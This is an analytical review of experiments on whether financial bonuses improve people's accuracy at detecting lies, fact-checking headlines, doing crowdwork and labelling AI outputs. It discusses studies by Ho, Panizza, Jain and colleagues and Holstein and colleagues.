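Motivated people might still focus on other wrong signs, for instance by treating fidgeting or tears as evidence of guilt. Dalhousie University's article gives the example of a judge who distrusts a nervous but innocent defendant. Relying on such signs could explain a score below 50%, because the more consistently someone follows a misleading sign, the more often they will be wrong. But neither this explanation nor the one based on words has direct support from measurements of what motivated observers pay attention to.

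Overconfidence has somewhat better support. In *Rich and Easy to Deceive?*, students who said they cared more about judging correctly were more confident (a correlation of 0.21) but hardly more accurate (0.07). On average, students were 70% confident and 56% accurate. The researchers asked about motivation only after the task, so they can't tell what caused the confidence. Still, the result matches one of the two findings from Porter and colleagues, that motivated observers were more confident.

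Confidence lowers accuracy only if it leads people to skip useful thinking. False feedback would then help by making them think again, as Woodworth proposed. But confidence is sometimes justified. In Belot and van de Ven's experiment, the gap between good and bad recommendations was 19 points for the most confident quarter of buyers' judgements and 12 points overall.

Hall and colleagues give two more reasons why trying harder may not help much. People may read faces and voices largely without conscious thought, and deliberate analysis can disrupt such a process. They may also lack the knowledge the task requires. In one of the 11 experiments, students who knew more about nonverbal cues scored higher on the test, but offering $50 to the top 5% made no difference.

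People seem to gain little from trying harder because they have little usable information to work with. By the formula for a rater's care, a person who is right 54% of the time when working carefully and guesses on 40% of the items will be right 52.4% of the time. A bonus that ended the guessing would add 1.6 percentage points. Researchers would need well over a thousand people in each group, each judging 12 videos, to detect that reliably. None of the lie-detection experiments that varied motivation had nearly that many, but an improvement so small would hardly be worth paying for.

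However, signs of lying aren't always absent, because computer programs can find some of them. Shuster and colleagues attached electrodes to speakers' cheeks and eyebrows, and a program used the muscle signals to classify about 73% of statements correctly. This figure overstates the program's accuracy because it uses the best result for each speaker from many time windows. The program also tended to do worse on speakers who fooled their partners more often, so the program and the partners may have used some of the same signs. Von Schenk and colleagues trained a program that classified written statements correctly 66.9% of the time. Every writer had written a true statement first and then a false one about an activity borrowed from someone else, so the program may have partly learned to recognize the effects of that procedure. Even so, the text contained patterns that paid readers didn't use.

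The simplest explanation for the null results is that people lacked knowledge they could use to spot lies. That doesn't explain why motivated students in the 2007 experiment did worse than the others. They may have relied on a misleading sign or judged too hastily, or the result may have come from an unlucky set of videos.

### Information compared with motivation

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, kept the incentive the same and changed what observers knew. They used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British television show in which two contestants secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged over £13,000. If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, the stealer takes it all, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Almost all contestants say beforehand that they will split, but 46% steal.

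In the first experiment, 615 people each watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. The researchers picked one estimate at random and paid up to $5 for it, under a formula that rewarded honest estimates. Observers were right 53.5% of the time. A program that used information such as the contestants' age, facial expressions, voice and words was right 65.6% of the time on clips it hadn't been trained on. Observers thought they had got 56.4% right, which was only slightly too high, but those who expected to do well did no better than those who didn't.

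Some of Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's observers learned after each guess what the contestant had really chosen, but this didn't make them more accurate. Under Porter and colleagues' theory, it might have helped, since these observers had a financial motive and the feedback gave them a chance to reflect. But the two results may not conflict, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy didn't tell anyone that skilled lie-catchers are rare, and they had no unpaid group.

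A second experiment tested warnings from the program. Everyone watched the same 20 clips, and two groups saw flags on four of them, one group before the clip and the other after it. Two flags marked a very likely stealer and two marked a very likely splitter. The flags were right three times out of four, but the researchers didn't tell observers this.

| Clips flagged as | No flag shown | Flag before clip | Flag after clip |
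|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to steal | 40.7% correct | 60.9% correct | 46.9% correct |
| Likely to split | 62.7% correct | 66.6% correct | 62.6% correct |

Only the rise from 40.7% to 60.9% was statistically significant. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that people who see a flag first look for evidence that supports it, while people who have already formed an opinion give it less weight. The effect depends on the quality of the flag, and a wrong flag shown early should also be more persuasive.

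The same thing happened with written statements. When von Schenk and colleagues gave judges the text program's prediction, accuracy was 56.5%, ten percentage points higher than without it, with the payment unchanged at £0.50. The judges still overruled the program too often, since following it every time would have made them right about 67% of the time.

Information about the speaker's situation can also help, as it did in Bond and colleagues' classroom experiment. According to *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, people who learn of a motive to lie no longer show the usual truth bias, and they take the content of a statement into account when judging it. CBCA, or criteria-based content analysis, assesses testimony by features of its content. No single experiment has compared motivation with information directly by giving some observers a bonus, some a useful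 clue and some both. Across separate experiments, though, clues have raised accuracy by ten points or more, while incentives have not yet reliably raised it.

### What might apply to AI text

All these observers judged human speakers or writers, so applying the results to raters of AI output is an inference. The written statements about weekend plans are the closest match to AI text. Their readers could not check the facts, and they did no better than chance even when offered a bonus for accuracy. A bonus would probably help raters just as little if they must guess from the text alone whether a chatbot is being sincere.

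The cues in AI text are all verbal, and in Hall and colleagues' experiments, effort improved memory only for words. A motivated rater might therefore be more likely to notice that the end of a long answer contradicts the beginning. But participants in those experiments saw the material only once, while raters can reread an answer. If a bonus helps with text, it more likely does so by persuading raters to reread or look something up.

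A bonus could also make raters more confident without making their labels more accurate, which would be a problem for developers who give more weight to confident labels. Developers can check for this by comparing raters' confidence with their accuracy on gold questions before and after introducing the bonus.

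## Does payment help people tell true claims from false ones?

Researchers have tested whether financial incentives make people work more carefully on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people choose among paid tasks. Most of the tasks in these experiments were brief, repetitive and low-paid, like much labelling, but did not involve judging whether claims were true.

### Bonuses for ordinary crowdwork

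Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers a fixed sum for each task and let them decide how many to do. They reported that higher pay made workers do more work but not better work. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, because a worker on a fixed rate earns most by finishing each task just well enough and starting another. Mason and Watts argue instead that better-paid workers also thought the work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than the rest. They also found that a quota, which pays only for a completed set of work, produced better results for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

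In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared 14 financial and social incentive schemes on a task closer to labelling, a content analysis in which people classify material by what it contains. The quality of the work varied little between schemes. Four schemes tied pay to performance, but the bonus was only 3 cents on top of 30 cents. According to Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, only one of those four differed significantly from the control, and it penalised workers for disagreeing with one another.

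Yin and colleagues offered much larger bonuses relative to the basic pay. Their workers did two tasks in a row for one cent each, plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for each task done well. Some clicked whichever of two buttons was green, more than 400 times in three minutes. Others looked for all five differences between two pictures. Workers offered 32 cents did no better than those offered 4, but changing the bonus between the two tasks had an effect. When the bonus rose from 4 cents to 32, workers' picture scores improved by 0.3 differences more than the scores of workers who stayed at 4. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, scores fell 0.76 differences behind those of workers who stayed at 32. Workers apparently judged the second bonus against the first. The analysis left out everyone who couldn't say whether the bonus had changed, so the effect may be weaker among workers who are less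 attentive to their pay.

Ho and colleagues found clearer benefits from payment. In their main experiment, they paid 1,000 workers 50 cents each to look for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article. They offered some workers another dollar for finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, and these workers found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without the offer. The statistical evidence was modest, but a second experiment with new workers produced a similar gain of 1.2 mistakes. The researchers then tried three other tasks.

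| Task | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of the $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes a minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images were identical | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers a minute | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No | No clear gain, from 95.2% accuracy |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | No | No clear gain, from 75.4% accuracy |

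Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps with "effort-responsive" tasks, in which people can do better by working harder. Workers had little room to improve on the handwriting task because most of the words were easy. They could have improved much more on the accented speech, but replaying the clip apparently didn't help when they couldn't make out a word.

The image task is more relevant to raters than the proofreading task because its scoring counted false alarms as errors. Half the image pairs were identical, so a worker who marked every pair as different would have scored 50%. Proofreaders' scores counted only the real mistakes they found, so a bonus could have raised those scores just by making people more willing to report doubtful spellings.

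### Why the crowdwork results conflict

The size of the bonus explains part of the disagreement. If extra care raises a worker's chance of earning a bonus from 50% to 80%, that care earns an average of 0.9 cents when the bonus is 3 cents, as in Shaw and colleagues' experiment, and 30 cents when it is a dollar. Ho and colleagues tested bonuses of 5 cents, 50 cents and a dollar on the proofreading task. The 5-cent bonus did little, and the 50-cent bonus achieved most of the gain seen with a dollar. Yin and colleagues' smallest bonus was already four times the basic pay, so all their bonuses may have helped about equally, but they had no group without a bonus for comparison.

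Workers' fear of losing their basic pay may explain another part. On Mechanical Turk, a requester can reject poor work, and the worker then goes unpaid and gets a worse approval rating. Ho and colleagues therefore write a worker's expected gain from producing work of quality q as

base pay × P(base pay | q) + bonus × P(bonus | q) − cost(q)

The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about how likely each payment is, and the last term is the effort the work takes. Raising the basic pay also gives workers a reason to take care if they believe better work is less likely to be rejected, but not if they are sure their work will be accepted.

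In the proofreading experiment, workers who got an extra dollar unconditionally also found 1.3 more mistakes than the control group. This result contradicts Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues attribute it to workers' fear that their work would be rejected. They argue that the tasks in earlier experiments were easy or had instructions that made clear what counted as acceptable. To test this explanation, Ho and colleagues told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee their basic pay. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it, as this explanation predicts.

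But the theory doesn't fit all of the figures. The published differences imply that workers with a guarantee found about 1.5 more mistakes when they got the unconditional dollar, although they had no reason to fear rejection. They may not have believed the guarantee, or they may have worked harder for a generous employer. Conditional payment cost 97 cents a worker, compared with $1.50 when everyone got the dollar, and the two groups did about equally well.

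The conditions for earning a bonus also matter. Workers who had to find every mistake that others had found did not clearly beat the control group, perhaps because some gave up. Workers who had to find five mistakes found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others had found. Both targets came to five, since the total was 20, but the second group didn't know the total and may have kept looking to be safe.

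### Paying for the truth about political news

People may know whether a news headline is true and still answer incorrectly. A Democrat may hesitate to call a headline true if it flatters Republicans, and a bonus for accuracy gives that person a reason to put accuracy before loyalty. Psychologists tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants judged 16 political headlines, half true and half false. Those offered a bonus could earn a dollar for getting at least 15 right, or 50 cents for 13 or 14.

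In the first experiment, people without the bonus got 10.43 headlines right on average, and people offered it got 11.01. The second experiment found a larger gain, from 10.02 to 11.01. The typical participant still fell short of the 13 correct answers needed to earn anything, so the improvement came from the prospect of money. The third and fourth experiments also found an improvement, and the third used a sample that matched the American population in age, sex, ethnicity and party.

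Nearly all of the gain came from true headlines, especially those that favoured the other party. In the first experiment, people without the bonus believed 38% of the true headlines that favoured the other party, and people with it believed 52%. The bonus also reduced partisan bias (how much more often people believed headlines that favoured their own party) by 31%. Across the four experiments, the bonus had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, whichever party they favoured. It increased belief in each of the eight true headlines and did not significantly reduce belief in any false one.

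With the bonus, people labeled fewer true headlines as false, but they did not catch more of the false ones. They became better at telling true headlines from false ones, but also more inclined to believe headlines in general. If raters responded the same way, the bonus would not help a developer who wants them to catch more falsehoods.

Both liberals and conservatives improved when offered a bonus. Conservatives went from 9.26 correct answers to 10.12. Liberals scored 10.93 without a bonus, and the published effect sizes suggest that they gained about half a correct answer with one, so paying both groups would have narrowed the gap by only about a fifth. The gap halves only when paid conservatives are compared with unpaid liberals. The difference between the two groups' gains in overall accuracy could be due to chance.

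The second experiment also offered some people up to a dollar for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like on social media. All participants then judged the headlines' accuracy, and some could earn a bonus for doing that well. Among people offered the accuracy bonus, those who could also earn the prediction bonus got 10.42 headlines right on average, compared with 11.01 for those who could not. Among people without the accuracy bonus, the averages were 9.78 with the prediction bonus and 10.02 without it. The second difference could be due to chance, but the two comparisons together show a significant loss of accuracy. Raters may face a similar conflict if they earn money for predicting which answer users will prefer and must also say which answer is true.

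It is less clear why the accuracy bonus changed people's answers. They may have admitted things they already believed, thought harder, or guessed what the fact-checkers who supplied the answers would say. To test the last possibility, the researchers offered some people in the fourth experiment no money, but told them that others value accuracy and promised feedback on their answers. These people also accepted more true headlines from the other side, and the effect was 63% as large as the effect of the bonus. This suggests that people weren't only guessing for money, although the promised feedback may also have encouraged them to match the fact-checkers' answers.

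A big enough reward should stop people from giving political answers they don't believe. *Sincerely misled* describes three experiments in which liberals and conservatives earned money for judging unfamiliar political messages correctly, and between 66% and 78% of the difference between them remained. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be sincere, or at least payment can't remove it. The part that disappeared may have been sincere too, because people who care more about being right may also reconsider what they believe.

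### Paying people to look things up

Participants in the headline experiments answered from what they knew, whereas a rater can often consult other sources. *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) tested payment when participants could do the same. Each participant saw one Facebook post about climate change, Covid-19 or nutrition and rated how scientifically valid it was. They could leave the page and search for as long as they liked. Some could double their fee of £0.70 by judging the post correctly.

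In the first experiment, with 2,384 people, 78.2% of the unpaid group and 80.1% of the bonus group were right, a difference that could be due to chance. The bonus did shift people towards firmer correct ratings, such as "definitely valid" for a valid post. Some of the posts came from well-known sources, which gave people an easy cue. Two posts described the same scientific article in similar words, and 90.7% of people judged the BBC News post correctly, compared with 77.3% for the *Daily Mail* post.

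The second experiment, with 3,003 people, used only sources that few participants knew. Some also saw a pop-up with tips from professional fact-checkers, such as leaving a page to see what other sites say about it and looking past the top search results.

| | No tips | Tips |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 64.6% correct | 66.2% correct |
| Bonus | 71.2% correct | 72.9% correct |

The bonus added almost seven percentage points with or without the tips. Among people without the tips, it also raised the median time spent on the post from 33 seconds to 48. This is the best evidence that payment can help ordinary people judge factual claims, because the sample was large, the experiment was preregistered, and half the posts were invalid.

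How the bonus worked is less clear. Both the bonus and the tips made people more likely to search in the way that fact-checkers recommend, and the tips did so more strongly. Yet the bonus improved accuracy more. Better searching therefore can't account for most of the money's effect, and people may have gained as much by reading the post carefully or searching in other ways. Money may still matter for getting people to search at all. In a 2024 experiment with 3,999 people on a mock social network, it was the only incentive that did so, according to Nieman Lab's *Are people more likely to accurately evaluate misinformation when the political stakes are high?*

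### Repeated falsehoods

People are more likely to believe a statement if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A repeated statement is easier to read and understand, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Illusory Truth Occurs Even with Incentives for Accuracy* (Brashier and Rand, 2021) tested whether a bonus would help people resist the effect. Nieman Lab's *Paying people to be more mindful of the truth is not a sure bet to accuracy* (2021) describes the experiment. Workers on Mechanical Turk first rated how interesting they found 16 trivia statements, some of them false (for example, that Angel Falls is in Brazil rather than Venezuela). They then judged those statements and 16 new ones as true or false. Half the workers were told that the researchers would pick one of their answers at random and pay them a dollar if it was correct.

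Repetition misled people whether or not they could earn a one-dollar bonus. In a second experiment, the researchers reminded workers of the bonus at every statement, and the result was the same. However, only one answer in 32 was eligible for payment, so replacing a guess with an answer sure to be correct was worth less than two cents on average.

A preregistered laboratory experiment with 321 people in Germany tested whether bonuses help people tell true statements from false ones. Participants saw 60 statements for 1.5 seconds each, then judged whether those and 60 new ones were true. One group gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each error, so a perfect score would earn €12. A second group gained or lost half as much, and a third received no bonus. People called 63% of the repeated statements true, compared with 51% of the new ones, and the bonus did not clearly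 reduce that gap. Participants were right 52.1% of the time with the larger bonus, 51.3% with the smaller one and 52.5% with none.

Participants tried harder when offered a bonus, spending 4.2 or 4.3 seconds on each statement, compared with 3.8 seconds in the group without one. But they knew so little about the statements that an average scorer in the best-paid group would have earned about 50 cents of the possible €12. The researchers had also asked them to switch off their phones, so they couldn't look anything up.

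Effort may be more useful when people first meet a claim. In *An initial accuracy focus prevents illusory truth*, Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh (2020) asked people to rate each statement's truth on first reading, and repetition then no longer made the statements seem truer later. According to Nieman Lab, this worked only for people who already knew something about the subject. Someone who knows that the cheetah is the fastest land animal can reject the claim that the leopard is, but someone who doesn't has nothing to check it against. Raters who don't know the subject may likewise find a popular misconception more plausible each time they see it in dozens of outputs, and a bonus wouldn't supply the missing fact.

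### A large prize and an AI assistant

A large prize seems to have done harm in an experiment by Max Lu and Bertrand Schneider of Harvard. *Fighting Misinformation with Artificial Intelligence — and Maybe Cash* (Nagelhout, 2025) describes the experiment, in which 300 people judged whether headlines were accurate. Some received a dollar for taking part, and others had a chance to win $250. Some could also open an AI-generated analysis of each headline's credibility.

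Lu and Schneider say that the prize alone reduced people's ability to detect misinformation, but the detailed results show that the decline was in judging true headlines. People offered only the prize recognised false headlines about as well as the control group but judged more true headlines to be false, so they were both more suspicious and less able to tell true from false. The bonus for judging political headlines had the opposite effect, because it led people to accept more true headlines.

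The AI analysis alone brought no noticeable improvement, but people with both the prize and the analysis did better than the control group. A quarter of the people who had the analysis never opened it, and nearly half of the answers were given without consulting it. The prize may have helped by making people use the analysis, or by making them take it more seriously.

This experiment deserves less weight than the larger ones because its groups were small, with about 75 people each if the researchers divided the 300 participants equally among four groups. It is also unclear whether accurate answers improved people's chances of winning the prize, since Nagelhout describes it as something they might win for taking part. If accuracy didn't affect their chances, the harm came from the excitement of a large prize, not from paying for accuracy.

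### Missing effort and missing knowledge

The results make more sense when sorted by what people probably lacked.

| What was probably missing | Task | What payment did |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Proofreading, comparing images, judging science posts | Usually improved accuracy |
| Willingness to credit the other side | Judging political headlines | Increased belief in true headlines, but caught no more false ones |
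| Knowledge or ability | Transcribing accented speech, judging repeated trivia | Brought no clear gain |
| A means of checking | Judging headlines with an optional AI analysis | Reduced accuracy without the analysis, improved it with the analysis |

The danger is that anyone can choose the category after seeing the result. If the bonus had failed on the science posts, it would have been easy to say that the participants lacked scientific knowledge. The categories can explain the pattern only if there is some way to identify what participants lack before anyone pays them a bonus.

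Ho and colleagues propose a way to test whether more effort would improve work on a task. Before introducing a bonus, an employer can run a small trial on fixed pay and see whether people who take longer do better. In their experiments, this correctly separated the two tasks where a bonus improved work from the two where it didn't. But four tasks is a small sample, and slower workers may also differ from faster ones in ability or conscientiousness. A better trial would randomly assign some raters to spend longer on each item, to test whether the extra time itself improves their labels.

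The German trivia experiment is the strongest evidence that lack of effort and lack of knowledge are separate problems. The bonus made people spend longer but did not change their accuracy. In the formula for a rater's care, their p was barely above 0.5, so increasing η could hardly improve their accuracy.

People who knew more about politics did not gain significantly more from the bonus for judging political headlines. They should have gained more if knowledge decides whether a bonus works, although the experiments could have missed a moderate difference. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking didn't gain significantly more either, and Brashier and Rand also found that analytic thinkers responded no better to their bonus.

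The idea that people hide what they believe also explains only part of the results. It explains why a bonus made people accept true headlines that favoured their opponents. But if people had also been pretending to believe false headlines that favoured their own side, the bonus should have made them stop, and it didn't. They may have sincerely believed those headlines, which would mean that the same person hid their beliefs about some headlines and was mistaken about others. Alternatively, the bonus may have made people rely more on familiar news outlets, which published many of the true headlines. When the researchers tested this by removing the outlets' names, the gains from the bonus looked somewhat smaller, but the experiment was too small to tell whether the names mattered.

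The most direct test is to vary both the payment and the thing people are supposed to lack. Panizza and colleagues did this with search tips, and Lu and Schneider with the AI analysis. If people need help before their effort is useful, a bonus should do more for those who get the help. It did in Lu and Schneider's experiment, but in Panizza and colleagues' experiment the bonus worked equally well with and without the tips. Both results can fit the sorting, since people who can already use a search engine may not need tips on how to search, but this explanation was again made after the result was known.

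The distinction between effort and knowledge therefore explains some of the failures, while the other two categories mostly describe what happened. A bonus may not increase effort even when effort would clearly help. Beck and colleagues' reviewers could check the AI system's emissions figures against the tables in front of them, which mainly requires care, but a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

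## Does a bonus improve the labelling of AI outputs?

Beck and colleagues offered their reviewers only a small bonus for accuracy. All 2,784 reviewers earned £1.95 for checking ten emissions figures. Just before they began, half of them read that the most accurate 10% would each get another £0.75. The offer was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, or about 4% of the basic pay. Even a reviewer who thought extra care would double their chance of winning, from 10% to 20%, could expect to gain only another 7.5 pence.

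The researchers presented each figure as an AI system's reading of a table in a company report, but they had prepared the figures by hand, basing the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. They scored reviewers only on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure. They used the first three tables to test whether early mistakes would make reviewers warier of the AI, and found no such effect.

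Reviewers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly, and the bonus didn't improve their accuracy. Reviewers who could win the bonus rejected slightly more figures, including slightly more correct ones, perhaps because they were more suspicious. Beck and colleagues consider the change too small to be meaningful.

Some errors were much easier to catch than others.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of reviewers who rejected it |
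|---|---|
| A spelling error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| It came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| It broke one of the rules for choosing a figure | 31% |

Reviewers did even worse on a table from BlackBerry's report. The suggested figure was right, but only 21% accepted it, because checking it required knowing two ways of calculating emissions from purchased electricity. Most crowdworkers lacked the knowledge these two tables required.

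The two hard tables may also have decided who won the bonus. The average score suggests that both were among the seven that counted. If so, a reviewer who misjudged only those two would have scored five out of seven and probably missed the top 10%. Careful reviewers without the relevant knowledge would have had little chance of winning, although they couldn't have known this beforehand.

The lack of an effect is hard to attribute to a small sample. The researchers also varied whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one. Accuracy was 68% with this requirement and 66% without it, a difference that was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' characteristics. The bonus comparison involved just as many people, so it would probably have revealed a gain of more than a few points.

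The typing requirement made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it, so people rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right ones. A developer who pays raters per item and asks them to justify every flag discourages flagging in the same way, and a small accuracy bonus might not offset this.

### Scepticism about AI

Reviewers' attitudes towards AI predicted their accuracy better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,230 of them had taken a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Reviewers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those who viewed AI favourably, so a developer who recruits crowdworkers without screening them may get mostly trusting raters.

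However, recruiting sceptics wouldn't necessarily improve labels. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, which favoured suspicious reviewers, and the same suspicion could lower accuracy with an AI system that was usually right. The results don't show how much of the sceptics' advantage came from being better at telling wrong figures from right ones, and how much from being readier to call any figure wrong. The researchers also didn't assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from other reviewers in ways the survey didn't measure.

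### Double pay for accurate fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a much larger bonus on work closer to ordinary AI rating. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, gave crowdworkers sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. For each sentence, raters saw the user's question and the chatbot's full reply, searched the web and judged whether the sentence was accurate. The recruitment site had screened the raters for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The researchers scored their labels against the majority verdict of three other raters with special training.

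The researchers had also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. They therefore wanted people mainly for sentences where the AI's confidence was low. They tested the bonus on 280 of these sentences, which the AI judged correctly only 60.5% of the time.

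Raters offered the bonus could double their pay for an hour by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% of them right. The experiment had six groups, with different raters in each. Two groups worked without AI help, two saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence, and two saw its reasoning and verdict as well.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
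|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Slightly lower |

Any of these differences could easily be due to chance, with p-values between 0.30 and 0.75. The comparisons with AI help are also harder to interpret than the one without it, because the raters who had both the help and the bonus worked a week later than the others.

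The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters with sentences that the AI had misjudged. Their accuracy on these was 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it. These raters never saw the AI's verdict, so its mistakes couldn't have influenced them. Jain and colleagues interpret the gain as an improvement on harder sentences, since unassisted raters without the bonus also did worse on the ones that the AI got wrong.

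However, accuracy on sentences that the AI had judged correctly was slightly lower with the bonus. It was 71.3% without the bonus and about 70% with it, as implied by the other published percentages. The gain on the misjudged sentences was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of several comparisons, so it may not replicate.

A change in suspicion could produce the same pattern. Suppose most of the AI's mistakes were false sentences that it had accepted. Raters who became more suspicious but no more discerning would do better on the sentences that the AI had misjudged and could do worse on the others. If most of its mistakes were true sentences that it had rejected, raters who became more willing to accept sentences as true could produce the same pattern. Jain and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for true and false sentences, so it's impossible to calculate d′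 and c or tell whether the bonus changed sensitivity or only the criterion.

Raters who could earn the bonus spent longer on each sentence. Like the players in the German trivia experiment, they appear to have tried harder without much benefit, although unlike the players, they could look things up.

### Why the bonus didn't stop people following the AI

Seeing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Without the bonus, raters who saw both were right 86% of the time on sentences the AI had judged correctly. Their overall score implies that they were right only about 45% of the time on sentences it had misjudged, compared with 61.4% for unassisted raters. This overreliance persisted when raters could earn the bonus, although Jain and colleagues cite earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which higher pay reduced overreliance.

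A bonus for accuracy discourages people from following an AI only if they believe they can do better. The typical rater in this experiment couldn't do better on most sentences. The AI was more accurate overall, and raters who saw its verdict without a confidence score couldn't easily tell that these were the sentences on which it was weak. The researchers warned them that the verdict might be wrong, but a rater who wanted the money and thought the AI was usually right still had good reason to agree with it.

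Showing raters only the search results and evidence worked better. Among raters without the bonus, it increased accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences that the AI had judged correctly, and did not measurably reduce accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy was six percentage points higher than without help, while the bonus was associated with an improvement of 1.6 points.

Practice may have helped about as much as the evidence did. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, after many had worked on similar tasks, unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Practice may not explain the whole increase, because the researchers didn't assign it at random and the better raters may have been more likely to return. For these more practised raters, the search results and evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence,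 reduced it to 70.0%.

Combining several people's labels improved accuracy even more. In another round with the evidence on display, individual labels were right 75.1% of the time and majority labels 84.5%. Combining labels costs more than a bonus because a developer has to pay several people to judge the same sentence.

### Paying people to think for themselves

A developer can also change what the bonus rewards. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the idea that people accept bad advice from an AI because accepting it takes no effort, whereas working out the answer does. If a correct answer earns the same reward either way, a sensible person will sometimes accept advice that is worse than their own judgement.

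In their model, a correct answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and working independently costs effort worth λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, accepting the advice pays at least as well as working whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The last term is the size of the distortion. Suppose a rater earns 6 pence for a correct answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer at a penny. The distortion is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. A rater who would be right 70% of the time by working it out themselves gains by accepting any advice that is at least 53% likely to be right. Doubling the reward to 12 pence halves the distortion but doesn't remove it.

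Holstein and colleagues propose an extra payment θ for people who work independently and get the answer right. The condition becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θP_H − λ)/(γ + β)

The distortion disappears when the payment θ equals λ/P_H, which is about 1.4 pence in this example. The person then accepts the advice only if the AI is at least as likely to be right as they are. A larger payment makes people reject some advice that is better than their own judgement.

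To test this, the researchers asked 180 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants had five minutes for up to 30 images. For each image, they saw the AI's suggested category and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or moved to another screen to choose a category themselves. The researchers picked ten images that people usually labelled better than the AI and ten that the AI usually labelled better. On the rest, the two were about equally good.

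The experiment had three groups of 60 participants. In every group, each participant could earn a bonus of up to £1.80 on top of a fixed £1, and earned more for correct answers, so the experiment compares different ways of paying out the same maximum bonus.

| Payment scheme | Any correct answer | Extra for a correct answer chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 6p | None |
| Flat bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
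| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50% |

The researchers chose the flat bonus so that accepting every suggestion would pay the same as always working independently. They expected a person working independently to need 20 seconds per image, and so to finish 15 images and get half of them right. Accepting every suggestion would take little time and yield 15 correct answers out of 30. An independent worker therefore had to earn twice as much per correct answer, 6 pence instead of 3.

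Both bonuses made people accept far fewer suggestions. The acceptance rate was 50.5% with payment for accuracy only, 13.0% with the flat bonus and 19.9% with the targeted bonus. People with the targeted bonus accepted 10.1% of suggestions on images that carried the bonus and 45.2% on the others.

Participants who accepted fewer suggestions didn't necessarily rely less on the AI. They could choose to work independently, pick the category that the AI had just suggested and collect the bonus. The rate of such matches was 45.4% with the flat bonus, 31.8% with the targeted bonus and 17.3% with neither. Some of these matches were honest, because anyone who correctly identifies an image will agree with an AI that has done the same. But several participants told the researchers that they had chosen to work independently and then copied the AI's suggestion to get the bonus.

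Much of the fall in acceptance was also on images where the AI usually did better than people, so they had good reason to accept its suggestions. On these images, people accepted 73.4% of suggestions when paid for accuracy only and 52.3% with the targeted bonus. On images where people usually did better, overreliance was already fairly uncommon, and acceptance fell only from 22.1% to 13.1%.

The effects on accuracy were small overall.

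| Images | Accuracy only | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| People usually better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| AI usually better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| About equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

Holstein and colleagues report that all these differences from the accuracy-only group are statistically significant, but the evidence appears weaker than they report. The targeted bonus produced an overall gain of 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size should give a t-value of about 0.5, not the published 5.04, and 0.5 is far too small to rule out chance. Even the gain of about seven points on images where people usually did better would give a t-value of only about 1.4. The fall in acceptance is large enough that this objection doesn't apply.

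The targeted bonus also slowed people down. They finished 23.6 images on average, compared with 25.4 for people paid for accuracy only, and they found the work more demanding. Multiplying speed by accuracy gives about 15 correct labels in five minutes with the targeted bonus and about 16 with accuracy-only pay. A developer who needs many labels quickly might prefer to pay for accuracy only.

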